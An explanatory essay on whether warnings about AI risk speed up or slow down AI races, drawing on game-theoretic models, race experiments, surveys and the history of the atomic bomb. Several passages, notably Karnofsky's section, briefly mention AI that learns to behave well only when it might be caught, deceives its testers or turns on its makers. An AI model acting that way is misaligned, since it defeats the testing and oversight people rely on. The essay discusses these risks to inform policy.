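Grace has argued for years that AI is not a true arms race. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but each keeps spending because it would lose if it stopped. In theory, either country could still get ahead and win. In AI, Grace wrote in TIME, the winner may be the advanced AI itself, so rushing may be the losing move.

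Whether AI development is an arms race depends on several facts that the phrase obscures: how much safety going slower adds, whether one developer's precautions protect everybody or only its own customers, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. Grace adds that even competitors in a true arms race can talk, make commitments, check on each other and lobby for regulation.

In April 2026, Grace answered the common objection that AI companies are plainly racing by distinguishing what people are doing from what is in their interest. Companies might all be rushing to build AI even though rushing is bad for them, just as chess champions can play aggressively but be badly mistaken about how to win if all the prizes are for checkers.

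Grace then suggested thinking of AI as a "Trojan horse race". Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to finish before its enemies, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities haul in their horses is not a good enough reason for a city to put the biggest one in its own town square. The distinction matters because companies use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and not trying to persuade their competitors to slow down, and both excuses require racing to be the best selfish strategy.

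The comparison doesn't specify how likely the soldiers are. If a city thought there was a 99% chance of treasure, and that its neighbour would use the treasure to conquer it, hauling might be a reasonable gamble. Grace claims only that speed is not clearly good, and experts' uncertainty supports this. When Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

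Some leaders might gamble even if they understood all this. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a person dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The essayist doubted that government leaders were thinking about this yet, but said the heads of AI companies might well be. Krueger told the committee that some people in the industry even want AI to replace humanity, as the next step in evolution. Telling these people about the risk of extinction will not necessarily slow them down.

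### The case against racing for selfish reasons

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue at greater length that racing is against a country's own interest. They start by granting most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI may be possible soon, that it may give its owner enough power to dominate the world, and that a hostile country may get it first and may already be trying.

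They argue that racing is still unwise because it makes several disasters more likely. The leading country could lose control of its AI. Even if it solved the technical problem of making AI obey its owners, a small group inside the country could use the technology to seize power, or a rival that expected to be dominated could attack. AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence by finding the hidden submarines and missiles that a country relies on for retaliation. Even a false suspicion that a rival could find them might make both sides quicker to launch.

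Supporters of racing often argue that safety research needs advanced models to study, so faster progress helps safety too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a bad result is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Laws and treaties take time too, and faster computers do little to shorten the process.

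Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. A country might have to be many generations of AI ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and they could close the gap by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, one country might gain an enormous lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate its rivals.

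This argument is harder to make when a rival is certain to race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, and in their illustrative payoffs, racing is slightly better than holding back alone. They consider the case unrealistic because no rival is certain to race, and a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. If the country races, however, it may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless and so cause the race it feared.

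They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, and took this as evidence that countries still had a choice. Governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and many developers released their models for anyone to download. But they count an actor as racing only if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others. A company that skips a month of safety tests to beat a competitor's launch might not count as racing, even though it is taking less care because of a rival.

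If the argument is right, leaders who fully understood it would have a selfish reason to cooperate. But if they took in only its starting assumptions, that AGI may bring domination and that an enemy may get it first, they would have a reason to hurry.

### Laws, employees and agreements

Laws can slow companies down even if their leaders are not worried. Frightened voters pressure legislators, who require safety tests or make developers pay for the harm they cause, until releasing an untested model costs more than waiting. Max Tegmark told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that Canada and the United States regulated AI less than sandwiches. He wanted something like clinical trials for new chatbots. Aguirre asked for liability laws that would hold both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems responsible whenever users cannot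 meaningfully control what an AI does. He also wanted a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

Companies can respond to regulation by threatening to leave. Calo found it telling that Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, also warned that OpenAI would pull out of Europe if the rules became too burdensome. Tegmark answered that the European Union passed its AI law anyway and OpenAI stayed. A small country might have less leverage. Liability also can't be enforced after extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It helps prevent extinction only if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent one that would kill everyone.

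Employees can act sooner than legislators. Training a frontier model takes rare skills, so a few worried specialists can delay a project by refusing to work on it or resigning. A company may also adopt precautions to keep these specialists. Karnofsky expects that as more AI companies promise to have their systems checked for danger, a company that refuses will put off potential employees and investors.

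People who resign over safety are often the ones who argued for it inside the company, so the company may move faster once they are gone. They may also start a competitor, as Amodei and Sutskever did. Investors do not always object to losing such people, and Calo noted in 2023 that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff. Resignations are therefore most likely to slow a race when the people leaving are hard to replace and do not join or found a rival.

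Finally, rivals who fear advanced AI could agree not to build it. If each preferred to hold back as long as the other did, but would rather race than hold back alone, they would be in what game theorists call an assurance game. Both sides would have to be concerned, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two well-argued objections to this hope. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that by the time America and China take AI seriously enough to fear it, both will also realise that a delay of a few months could leave them behind forever. Any treaty would then be unstable, because "'breakout' is too easy". The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the people who fear AI are right, building it is the same as firing it. A country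 that kept its promise not to build AI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one that turned out to be obedient.

The essayist replies that the two cases are more alike than Ash thinks, since a country that "fires" first may be destroyed by its own weapon. If both sides take that risk seriously enough, neither wants to build the machine while the other is holding back. This can be true even if they think disaster is less likely than not, provided they consider it much worse than winning is good.

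Secret projects remain a problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor, but that better algorithms may eventually make them unnecessary. If algorithms keep improving, an agreement is easier for rivals to check now than it will be later. They also consider a system in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. This might gain time, but it could end in missile strikes if sabotage stopped working, and they are unsure whether it is worth the risk.

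### Would powerful people rally behind safety?

Laws and agreements require powerful people to take the danger seriously. The five people who met in October 2013 disagreed about how hard it would be to persuade powerful people to do so. Karnofsky expected serious cooperation once people recognised a technology as dangerous. He thought it was "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up" if you said that a technology had military implications and required care.

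Yudkowsky mentioned the physicist Leo Szilárd, who struggled to get colleagues to take a nuclear chain reaction seriously, and doubted that a president today would act on a scientist's letter. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and received $100 million, though he admitted that Church had done more than send one letter. Amodei also said that NASA takes asteroids seriously despite the tiny risk of a collision. He believed that the military research agency DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety worries.

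Yudkowsky thought it all depended on how easy a danger was to understand. He ranked asteroids as the easiest, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not nanotechnology or AI. Amodei considered this too pessimistic, and remembered DARPA's staff being more worried about biology than he thought was justified.

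Amodei's examples of success include two very different outcomes, since DARPA, as he remembered it, held back from something dangerous, while Church got money to do more research. Yudkowsky saw that AI might get the money without the restraint. He thought that if recognised leaders in AI declared that the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, they might get their $100 million, but he was less sure that anyone could explain safe AI to politicians. Karnofsky said he strongly disagreed.

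Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how much attention AI risk would get. Within ten years, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction, and in 2026 three professors explained superintelligence to a parliamentary committee. But he also feared that politicians would find it easier to support AI than to support making it safe, and he could still be right about that despite the attention.

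### Which messages to spread

By 2023, Karnofsky was more worried about how powerful people would react. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, he describes someone trying to interest a friend in AI risk. The friend will not care about the danger unless he first believes that AI could be tremendously powerful, so the conversation starts there. But the power is easier to understand than the danger. The friend accepts that AI could be powerful, decides that people or countries he likes had better build it first, and goes to help them.

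Karnofsky said the friend in this story had adopted a "competition" frame, in which the main question is whether the right people will build powerful AI. He wanted the friend to adopt a "caution" frame, in which everyone may lose if anyone hurries. He had some sympathy with both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He had seen similar things happen in "multiple significant instances", but said he should not identify them, so readers cannot check them. He was especially worried about national security officials, whom he considered obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten the whole world.

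He therefore advises against telling people, without further explanation, that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, or that AI is dangerous. A vague warning of danger can have the same effect as the first message, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". The concern it raises can also fade. If people worry only about obvious misbehaviour, they may relax and develop AI as fast as they can once companies fix it, even though the AI may only have learned to behave well when it might be caught.

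Karnofsky most wants to spread the message that AI could turn on the people who build it, which gives people a reason not to rush, whichever side they are on. He also wants people to understand why reassuring tests can mislead, and to expect companies to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they release it. He recommends talking repeatedly with people you know rather than writing posts that spread widely, and hopes that listeners will learn enough to defend their view in a detailed argument.

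Karnofsky had tried to follow similar rules in his essays on AI. He wrote about the "most important century" partly because a century seemed unlikely to excite the people he was most worried about. He raised the danger of uncontrolled AI before discussing how soon it might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He was not sure he had got all the trade-offs right.

His advice works best for small audiences. A law needs support from millions of people, most of whom will never have a long conversation about why an AI might deceive its testers. They will hear a slogan or a headline and repeat it in their own words. Someone who wants a treaty may have to accept that many listeners will misunderstand and hope that more of them become cautious than competitive.

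### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether people who hear a warning about advanced AI remember its power or its danger. Those who expect warnings to speed up the race think that listeners remember the power and forget the danger, partly because a machine that turns on its makers sounds like science fiction. Their opponents can reply that science fiction has made this idea familiar to everybody. Both could be right, since a defence official may remember the power and a parent the danger. Asking people whether they are worried about AI does not distinguish these effects, because a worried person may want the government either to stop racing or to win. It would be more useful to give people a warning, wait a month and then ask which of those outcomes they want.

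The effect also depends on who hears the warning first, because one person can start a company, while stopping a race takes many people. Suppose a warning reaches 50 people rich enough to found an AI company, and each has a 2% chance of doing so because of it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. In the 2000s and early 2010s, much of the audience were technologists and investors, who could act within months. Voters and legislators mostly heard the warning later, and they need years to act. But one more founder adds less to a race that already has many competitors, whereas each new supporter still helps to pass a law. The same warning could therefore have sped up the race in 2010 but could slow it down now.

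For America and China to reach an agreement, both must fear advanced AI, and each must also believe that the other's fear is sincere and not a pretence to gain time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions that Xi Jinping referred in a speech to the risk of losing control of AI, but describes the remark as hard to interpret. Chinese officials may have just as much trouble interpreting an American chief executive who warns of extinction while building the largest data centre in the world. Either government could prove its sincerity by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. But inspectors might also learn secrets worth stealing, so a government that truly fears AI may refuse to let them in, just as a bluffing government would.

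## What do models and experiments say about how fear changes a race?

A small game with invented numbers can show how frightened a company or government would have to be before it preferred to wait. Two sides each choose whether to race to build advanced AI or wait. If only one side races, it wins 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each gets 5, and if both wait, each gets 0. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, in which case both sides lose 1,000 instead of getting these payoffs.

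Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe with one racer and p₂ the chance with two. On average:

- a lone racer gets 10(1 − p₁) − 1,000p₁;
- the side it leaves behind gets −10(1 − p₁) − 1,000p₁;
- two racers each get 5(1 − p₂) − 1,000p₂.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race, rival waits | Wait, rival waits | Race, rival races | Wait, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% with one or two racers | 4.95 | 0 | −0.025 | −14.95 |
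| 10% with one or two racers | −91 | 0 | −95.5 | −109 |
| 10% with one racer, 12% with two | −91 | 0 | −115.6 | −109 |

At 0.5%, each side does better by racing, regardless of what its rival does. So both race, and each ends up very slightly worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, though with these numbers it barely meets the definition.

If racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a side does much better to wait if its rival waits. But if the rival races, the chance is 10% whatever the side does, so the side loses less by racing too. This is an assurance game, in which each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. The more both sides fear catastrophe, the less trust they need in order to wait. At 10%, a side should wait if it sees at least a 13% chance that its rival will wait, while at 2% it would need to see at least a 59% chance.

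In the last row, a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, perhaps because either hurried project could cause one. The extra two percentage points of risk lower the second racer's payoff by about 20, while avoiding being left behind raises it by only about 13, so waiting is best even when the other side races.

### What a warning changes

If a rival waits, a leader gains by racing only when V(1 − p₁) is greater than Dp₁, where V is the value of the prize, D is the loss from a catastrophe, and p₁ is the chance of catastrophe if he alone races. With V = 10 and D = 1,000, p₁ must be below V/(V + D) = 10/1,010, or about 1%. A warning that pushes the leader's estimate of p₁ above that threshold should make him willing to wait if his rival does.

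But the same warning may also convince him that advanced AI is worth 100 instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 100/1,100, or about 9%. Suppose the warning also raises his estimate of the danger from 2% to 8%. Before, he preferred to wait, because he would have lost 10.2 on average by racing alone. Now he expects to gain 12 from it, so he prefers to race even though his estimate of the danger has quadrupled.

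Fear of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a side can't be left behind while its rival waits. The fear matters once the rival is racing. With the original payoffs and p₁ at 10%, a side should then join only if doing so adds less than about 1.3 percentage points to the danger. If the loss from being left behind is 100 instead of 10, that limit rises to about 9 points.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nearly the same game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The essayist points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and that Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero". By their own estimates, at least some of these men should therefore prefer a mutual halt to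 winning, provided they think catastrophe is bad enough.

That condition matters a great deal, because a leader who considers catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good should race alone at any risk below 33%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against relying much on the numbers in their payoff tables beyond how they rank the outcomes, and the same caution applies to the 1,000 here.

### More rivals and more information

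*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be instead of just whether to race. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

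A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with µ = 2, in which differences in capability can count for twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
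|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, because each team has to beat more competitors. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

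Information can be dangerous because teams can use it to judge when skipping precautions will help them win. A team that knows it is weak may skip them to stay in contention, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind may skip them to stay ahead. But it is sometimes safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

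The model has no separate variable for fear, but fear affects enmity (e). Enmity is the difference in payoff between winning and seeing a rival succeed, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. In the two-player game, e is 20/1,010, or about 0.02. A warning that makes disaster look worse therefore lowers e and makes teams more careful, while one that makes a rival's victory look worse has the opposite effect.

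These results assume that somebody always builds the AI, so fear in this model can make the winner more careful but can't lead every team to stop. If teams could stop, or agree on rules and check that everyone followed them, they could reach higher levels of safety than those in the table. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a solution, along with merging teams and building trust between them.

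### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, making people more afraid of the catastrophe itself may not slow a race at all. His model, which he first released in December 2025, compares deploying advanced AI first with letting a rival do so. In its simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize:

- the first side gets πV − (1 − π)D − I;
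- the other side gets −(1 − π)D.

Here V is the value of the prize, π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the harm to each side from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. Each side prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but the side that deploys first loses on average unless the prize is worth at least 112. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost 2,000, the lower figure stays the same and the upper one rises to 223, so both sides would rush to deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

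The cancellation depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the rival will deploy if you do not. If both sides can hold back and get 0, as in the two-player game, then D matters again, and each should wait unless the prize is worth more than 112. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint is stable if misaligned AI would do enough harm. He says they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. If so, the same warning could slow a race if it came before the race began but have no effect afterwards.

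The other assumption is that the danger is the same whoever deploys. A developer who thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85% has an extra reason to go first, a "saviour premium" worth 5% of D. If D is 1,000, the premium is 50, and the developer would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. This is a mathematical version of the reasoning Tan attributes to Amodei and Musk. Doubling D doubles the premium, so fear of catastrophe clearly speeds up the race here. But the premium becomes a penalty for a developer who thinks its rival's AI is safer. If the percentages were reversed, the developer would let the rival go first unless the prize was worth more than 60.

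For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would by itself shock the competitors into slowing down. He thinks it would have to lead to new rules, such as making a developer forfeit a large deposit if it deploys AI without a safety certificate, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, the loser's share would have to be almost half. The deposit would have to be twice what a global catastrophe would cost one side, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though a smaller deposit would still help. So even in his model, fear can slow the race if it leads legislators to change the payoffs.

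Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep building.

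In this model, however, one company's restraint affects the others. If a company can convince its rivals that it has committed to moving slowly and safely, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A frightened company would therefore have a selfish reason to make that commitment, but only if its rivals could see that it was real. The model's result about more companies assumes that the industry's total resources stay the same. A warning that attracted new investors as well as new companies would make AGI arrive sooner, because giving each company more resources always does so in the model. Whether it would also make AGI more dangerous depends on how many companies there are.

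### Races in which players copy success

The players in these models decide by calculation. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), for example, they copy whoever is doing well. Some players always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A player who never follows the rules has a probability p of suffering this setback.

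When the final prize is close and very large, two safe players share it. Two unsafe players also share it, but they get it s times as fast and lose it with probability p. Safety is better for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from any safe opponent, so players drift towards safety without being made to only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but players copy the unsafe winners.

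When the final prize is far off, players care more about what they earn along the way, and safe behaviour usually spreads unless the risk is low. At some low levels of risk, players are more cautious than is good for them, and a regulator could raise their average earnings by encouraging them to take more risk. Telling people that advanced AI is near could therefore make them less careful, even if the message was meant to frighten them. Han and colleagues recognise that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly affect a race, but they leave it out of their model.

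In the model, a setback hurts only the player who caused it. If the players share the damage instead, the results stay the same when the prize is within reach, but unsafe play becomes more attractive when the prize is remote. Adding players widens the range of conditions in which regulation is needed, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player who wins.

These models also assume that every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this assumption by placing players in networks. Arranging them in a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Much less unsafe behaviour survived in networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest. If the AI industry resembles those networks, frightening a few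 influential companies might have more effect than frightening many small ones.

These models are hard to apply to extinction because their players learn from each other's losses. A company can decide to be more careful after watching a rival's unsafe product fail, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors to copy. A warning is useful because it might change what people do before they have any experience to copy, and models based on imitation leave out that effect.

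### An experiment with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race like this on people. They recruited 471 participants online; 340 finished, and the main analysis included 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person.

In every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on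 the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by 0.34 standard deviations compared with the 60% group and 0.32 compared with the 90% group. These small to moderate effects are uncertain because the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

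Participants' willingness to take risks did not predict how they played, though the researchers had also expected it to matter. To measure it, they had participants choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70.

The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do next. In the simpler regressions, players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it next. But the researchers' preplanned analysis accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall, and there the odds rose by only about a third, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences in recklessness between pairs.

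The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step ahead in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to do so again. The researchers had not planned to test the effect of position, and they warn that none of these patterns proves that one move caused the next. On this evidence, the rival's behaviour mattered most. Position mattered in some situations, the level of risk mattered a little at most, and attitude to risk did not matter.

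The game's rules may explain why a 90% risk did not frighten players more. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing safe, so a player could fully understand the danger and still take the risk once.

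More importantly, only a winner could suffer a setback, whereas extinction would kill the loser too. Fernández Domingos and Han chose private risk to isolate each player's own incentives. To test fear of a shared catastrophe, they would need a group in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings. The experiment also can't show how much more safely people would have acted without a rival, because every participant had one.

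### Experiments with messages

The race experiment changed the danger itself, whereas a warning changes only what people believe about it. Experiments that give people different messages are therefore a closer test of the argument about spreading concern, but few have measured whether the message makes people want to slow down or speed up.

One that did is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey of Americans by a research centre then at Oxford. Everyone read that experts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while others read one of three short news articles:

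- a security official urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk was quoted in an article that said the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking was quoted in an article that gave the same warning about war, but he asked people to use AI for the good of all.

They then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

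Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed participants' views. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, which is some of the best direct evidence that a frightening message can make people less keen to race. The call to beat China had little effect either way, which is mildly reassuring if such talk was feared to win people over easily. But all participants had already read about the arms race, so the extra article may have added little.

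The Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war but failed, which is a reason for caution. Perhaps Hawking's appeal to humanity distracted people from the danger, or perhaps one of the three articles succeeded partly by luck. People also didn't see racing and cooperating as opposites. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI. GovAI concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that the two policies conflict.

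The danger in that experiment was war between two countries, not uncontrollable AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard in March 2026, covers extinction but not the speed of AI development. It reports the views of 89 people before and after a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

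People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Of them, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The study shows that an evening's discussion can increase concern, at least for a few hours, but it can't show what the listeners wanted done about it.

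### Would companies and states behave the same way?

The models are most useful for identifying which belief a decision depends on. If a chief executive says she must race because her rival will deploy anyway, Tan's algebra shows that describing the catastrophe more vividly is unlikely to change her mind, but evidence that the rival would stop might. A government adviser who thinks the rival is merely less careful could offer it better safety methods, which would shrink the saviour premium.

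The numbers apply much less well to the real race. Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe with one racer, let alone how much a second would add, and the third row of the first table depends entirely on that increase. Leaders can also pick the estimate that suits them. A director who wants to race can assume that the danger is the same whatever his company does, and no model can rule that out.

Companies and states are also made up of people with different interests. A company's chief executive may value fame, its investors may be able to sell their shares before anything goes wrong, and its engineers may be more frightened than either. In a state, the officials who assess the danger are rarely the ones who decide, and an election can replace all of them. The payoffs that matter are those of whoever makes the decision at the time, so a warning might have more effect by changing who decides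 than by changing what everybody believes.

States also choose more than once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models American and Chinese efforts as a series of strategic interactions. When choices repeat, each country can answer restraint with restraint and punish a broken promise, which it couldn't do if they chose only once. But if one side believes the next system will settle the contest, it expects no later round and will choose as it would in a one-off game.

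The participants in the race experiment were strangers playing for a few pounds, with two minutes to make each decision. A company board has more time, more advice and more to lose, which could make it calmer or much more afraid of coming second. The players also saw every move their rival made, whereas companies often have to guess how careful their competitors are being. If people do copy a rival's recklessness, a false rumour of it could be enough to make them reckless too. Published safety tests might then slow a race even if they made nobody more afraid, because each company could see that its rivals were still testing.

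## Did fear speed up or slow down earlier dangerous technologies?

Governments and scientists have already faced choices like those in the models, over nuclear weapons and engineered germs, and historians can often tell who was afraid, what they feared, and what they did next. Some people feared the technology itself, no matter who had it, while others feared that a rival would get it first. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb feared both.

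### The American atomic bomb

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. He patented it the next year and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked what good a secret patent could do, and the historian said he thought Szilárd was trying to get the British authorities to fund his research. They didn't, and Wellerstein sees no good reason why they should have. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so Szilárd didn't know what process would drive the reaction, and he planned to start looking with the wrong elements. His warning in 1934 was mostly a guess, though Yudkowsky used him in 2013 as an example of how hard it is to get a warning heard.

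Physicists discovered fission in late 1938, and Szilárd asked his colleagues not to publish on chain reactions. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his measurement of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, which would mean that a laboratory result did more to start the race than any warning.

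By then Szilárd feared a German bomb, and he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account that this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that it made much difference. Roosevelt set up a small committee to pay for experiments, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth attempting during the war. Then British scientists reported that the United States might find it fairly easy to build one. The American committee's chairman did not pass the report on, so a British visitor took the argument directly to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took over the work and expanded it, and in late 1942 the army began building a bomb.

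Bush therefore acted when he heard that a bomb was feasible, two years after Roosevelt had been warned of the danger. Fear was still relevant, because the British work had begun with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham who calculated in 1940 how little uranium a bomb would need and worried that German physicists could do the same calculation.

Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022), an essay for people worried about AI, gives three reasons why the Germans decided against a large programme in June 1942. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Only the last reason involves fear of the technology,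 and the other two would probably have been enough without it.

Fear of Germany helped start the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist resigned for that reason, and Rotblat kept his reason quiet under threat of deportation. By the time Germany surrendered, the project had thousands of workers, a budget of $2 billion and another enemy to use the bomb on, Japan. Szilárd and about 70 others signed a petition to restrict the bomb's use, but it never reached President Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

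Belfield thinks the scientists' campaigning and labour plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. Wellerstein doubts that the timing would have changed without Einstein's letter. These views are compatible, since Wellerstein is judging a single letter and Belfield the whole effort of a generation of physicists. But a decade looks like the upper end, because the United States paid for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in peacetime once it had a new rival.

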